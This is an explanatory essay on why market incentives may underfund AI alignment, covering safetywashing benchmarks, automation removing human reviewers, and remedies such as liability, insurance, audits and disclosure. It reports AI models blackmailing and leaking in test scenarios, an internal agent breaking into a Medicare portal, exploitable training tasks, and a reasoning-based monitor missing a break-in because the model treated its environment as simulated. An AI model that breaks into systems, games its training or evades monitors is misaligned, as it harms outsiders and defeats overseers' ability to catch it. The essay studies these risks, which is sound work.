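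Scores on two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated with capability at 0.79 and 0.62, about as strongly as the capability tests correlated with one another (about 0.68 on average). A developer could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. They also describe the criticism that such benchmarks measure "business alignment", or how well a model does jobs such as summarising and completing code. Customers already pay for that, so it needs no special support. However, more capable models did worse on a benchmark that measures power-seeking and harm in text-based games.

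The models in that study are long out of date. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, and later added more. The table gives the correlation between models' scores on general knowledge and reasoning and their scores on each of three other tests, where a higher score is better or safer.

| Test | Original models | With later additions |
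|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | +0.60 | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to trick the model | +0.08 | +0.34 |

More knowledgeable models were better at the work customers want, but they were no more likely to avoid blackmail and leaks. In the original group they were somewhat less likely to, though this link weakened when Wang and colleagues expanded the group to 40 models, and the margin of error is wide. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar, which suggests that safety depends partly on developers' choices.

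A buyer can't rely on a single safety score either. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got the best safety score of 18 models on a test of whether they would carry out harmful tasks. The test counts a failed attempt as safe, so the model may have scored well partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks. On another benchmark, it judged 96% of harmless agent records to be unsafe, more than any other model.

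Researchers disagree about whether a model that does well on some alignment behaviours tends to do well on others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 37 of these behaviours and found that they cohere into one general factor. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed the 2024 data and found that many safety benchmarks not tied to capability were only weakly correlated, except for three that test similar tricks. A general factor would support the market argument, but it could simply mean that careful developers work on many problems at once. It wouldn't prove that fixing the faults customers notice also fixes the others, and neither analysis can cover behaviour that appears only when nobody is testing.

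### Rewards that come too late

Market pressure has time to correct faults that first appear in minor incidents. Developers also sometimes act before a public scandal. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as opportunities to cheat. Separately, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Some of this was self-interested, since the company was also protecting its models from theft.

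Warnings are less useful if the first serious failure is also a disaster, or if it happens before there is a product to sell. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* points out that the usual approach to product safety evaluates a system only after it is built. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it entered the portal before any customer could have judged it.

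Sales may also give developers little reason to prevent harms that appear long after a model's release. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, so if a fault surfaced after two years, the company would lose few sales of the model that had it, though the fault could damage the reputation of later models. Today's customers also get little from methods for aligning much more powerful future models, unless those methods improve today's products too.

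### How reliability can raise the stakes

Even alignment work that buyers pay for can increase some risks. In the earlier cost model, a company stops checking an AI's work once its accuracy passes about 98%. The company then loses the reviewer, who was also the person most likely to notice a rare harmful act.

Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, and a reviewer would stop nine in ten of those attempts. An upgrade then makes the model more accurate without changing how often it makes such attempts.

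| How the company uses the model | Tasks per year | Harmful attempts | Attempts that nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade, with review | 1 million | 10 | 1 |
| After it, without review | 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| After it, without review and with more work | 10 million | 100 | 100 |

The more reliable model causes a hundred times as many serious incidents, although its behaviour on any one task is no worse. The upgrade would also have to make harmful attempts a hundred times rarer to cancel this out. Some upgrades may come close, particularly if most serious harm comes from ordinary mistakes. But Rabanser and colleagues exclude value alignment from their reliability metrics, so a company could see all those scores improve without learning anything about the rate in the table.

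The evidence that companies behave this way is mostly indirect. People who build agents describe giving them more autonomy as they prove reliable, and programmers skip reviews where they expect little harm. By April, Anthropic's use of autonomous agents had grown beyond the scale its traditional access controls and monitoring were built for.

Companies can replace human reviewers, who get bored, with automatic monitors. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the break-ins, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A different set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case because the monitor relied on that reasoning and treated the environment as simulated.

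### Making someone pay

Governments can try to change who pays or what buyers are able to see. Different gaps need different remedies.

| Alignment work | Why buyers pay too little | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm to outsiders | Other people bear the loss | Liability and compulsory insurance |
| Making models behave well when unobserved | Customers' tests can't reveal it | Audits of how developers train and monitor models |
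| Containing models before release | There is no customer yet | Liability and compulsory incident reports |
| Preparing for more powerful models | The benefit comes after the sale | Requirements that apply to every developer |

Liability is the most direct remedy for harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, a developer that had to pay for all $50 million of harm would spend $10 million to prevent it. But liability works only when victims can trace the harm to its source. If they trace only one incident in five, the developer would have to pay five times the damage for each incident traced to face the full expected cost. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

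Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money and give insurers a reason to demand precautions. It would also cover companies that would otherwise choose to go uninsured. But insurers can't detect hidden misalignment any better than buyers can, so they would have to base premiums on things they can check, such as whether an agent has access to the internet.

Audits can give buyers something to pay for. Few customers could judge a technical case that a model is aligned, but many could rely on an auditor's opinion, as investors do with company accounts. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the break-ins for an initial eight weeks, with access to its records and to employees, who may share confidential information. An auditor with such access can check how carefully the developer works, though it still can't see how a model behaves when unobserved. Anthropic found, for instance,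 that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which no customer could have discovered.

Disclosure has worked in simpler markets. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and led diners to choose cleaner restaurants. Public ratings in health care also changed providers' behavior, but led some to select their patients to protect their scores. AI developers could similarly publish only the benchmarks on which their models do well.

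Erlei and colleagues tested the disclosure of accuracy ratings with 330 people, who each made 30 decisions about loans, skin cancer and fake hotel reviews. For each decision, people could rely on themselves or choose one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%, but a third of the lemons had the same high accuracy rating as the good systems. Showing people the ratings still helped them avoid lemons, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons.

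The ratings became less useful as lemons became more common. With three lemons among the ten systems, seven of the eight highly rated systems were good. With nine lemons, only one of the four highly rated systems was good. Similarly, passing a safety test means little if most models with hidden faults would pass too. The participants also learned after each decision whether the system had been right, but buyers of a model with a rare hidden fault would not get that feedback.

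For the most important rules, Baum and colleagues recommend removing the forbidden action from the agent's options, as a bank does when it requires two people to approve a payment, so that compliance doesn't depend on the model's choices. They also suggest lowering goal pressure, which would make violations rarer but not impossible. Buyers can verify an agent's permissions, and will probably pay for limits that protect their own money and data. They have much less reason to pay for limits that keep an agent away from other people's systems, especially if those limits stop it from finishing the job.
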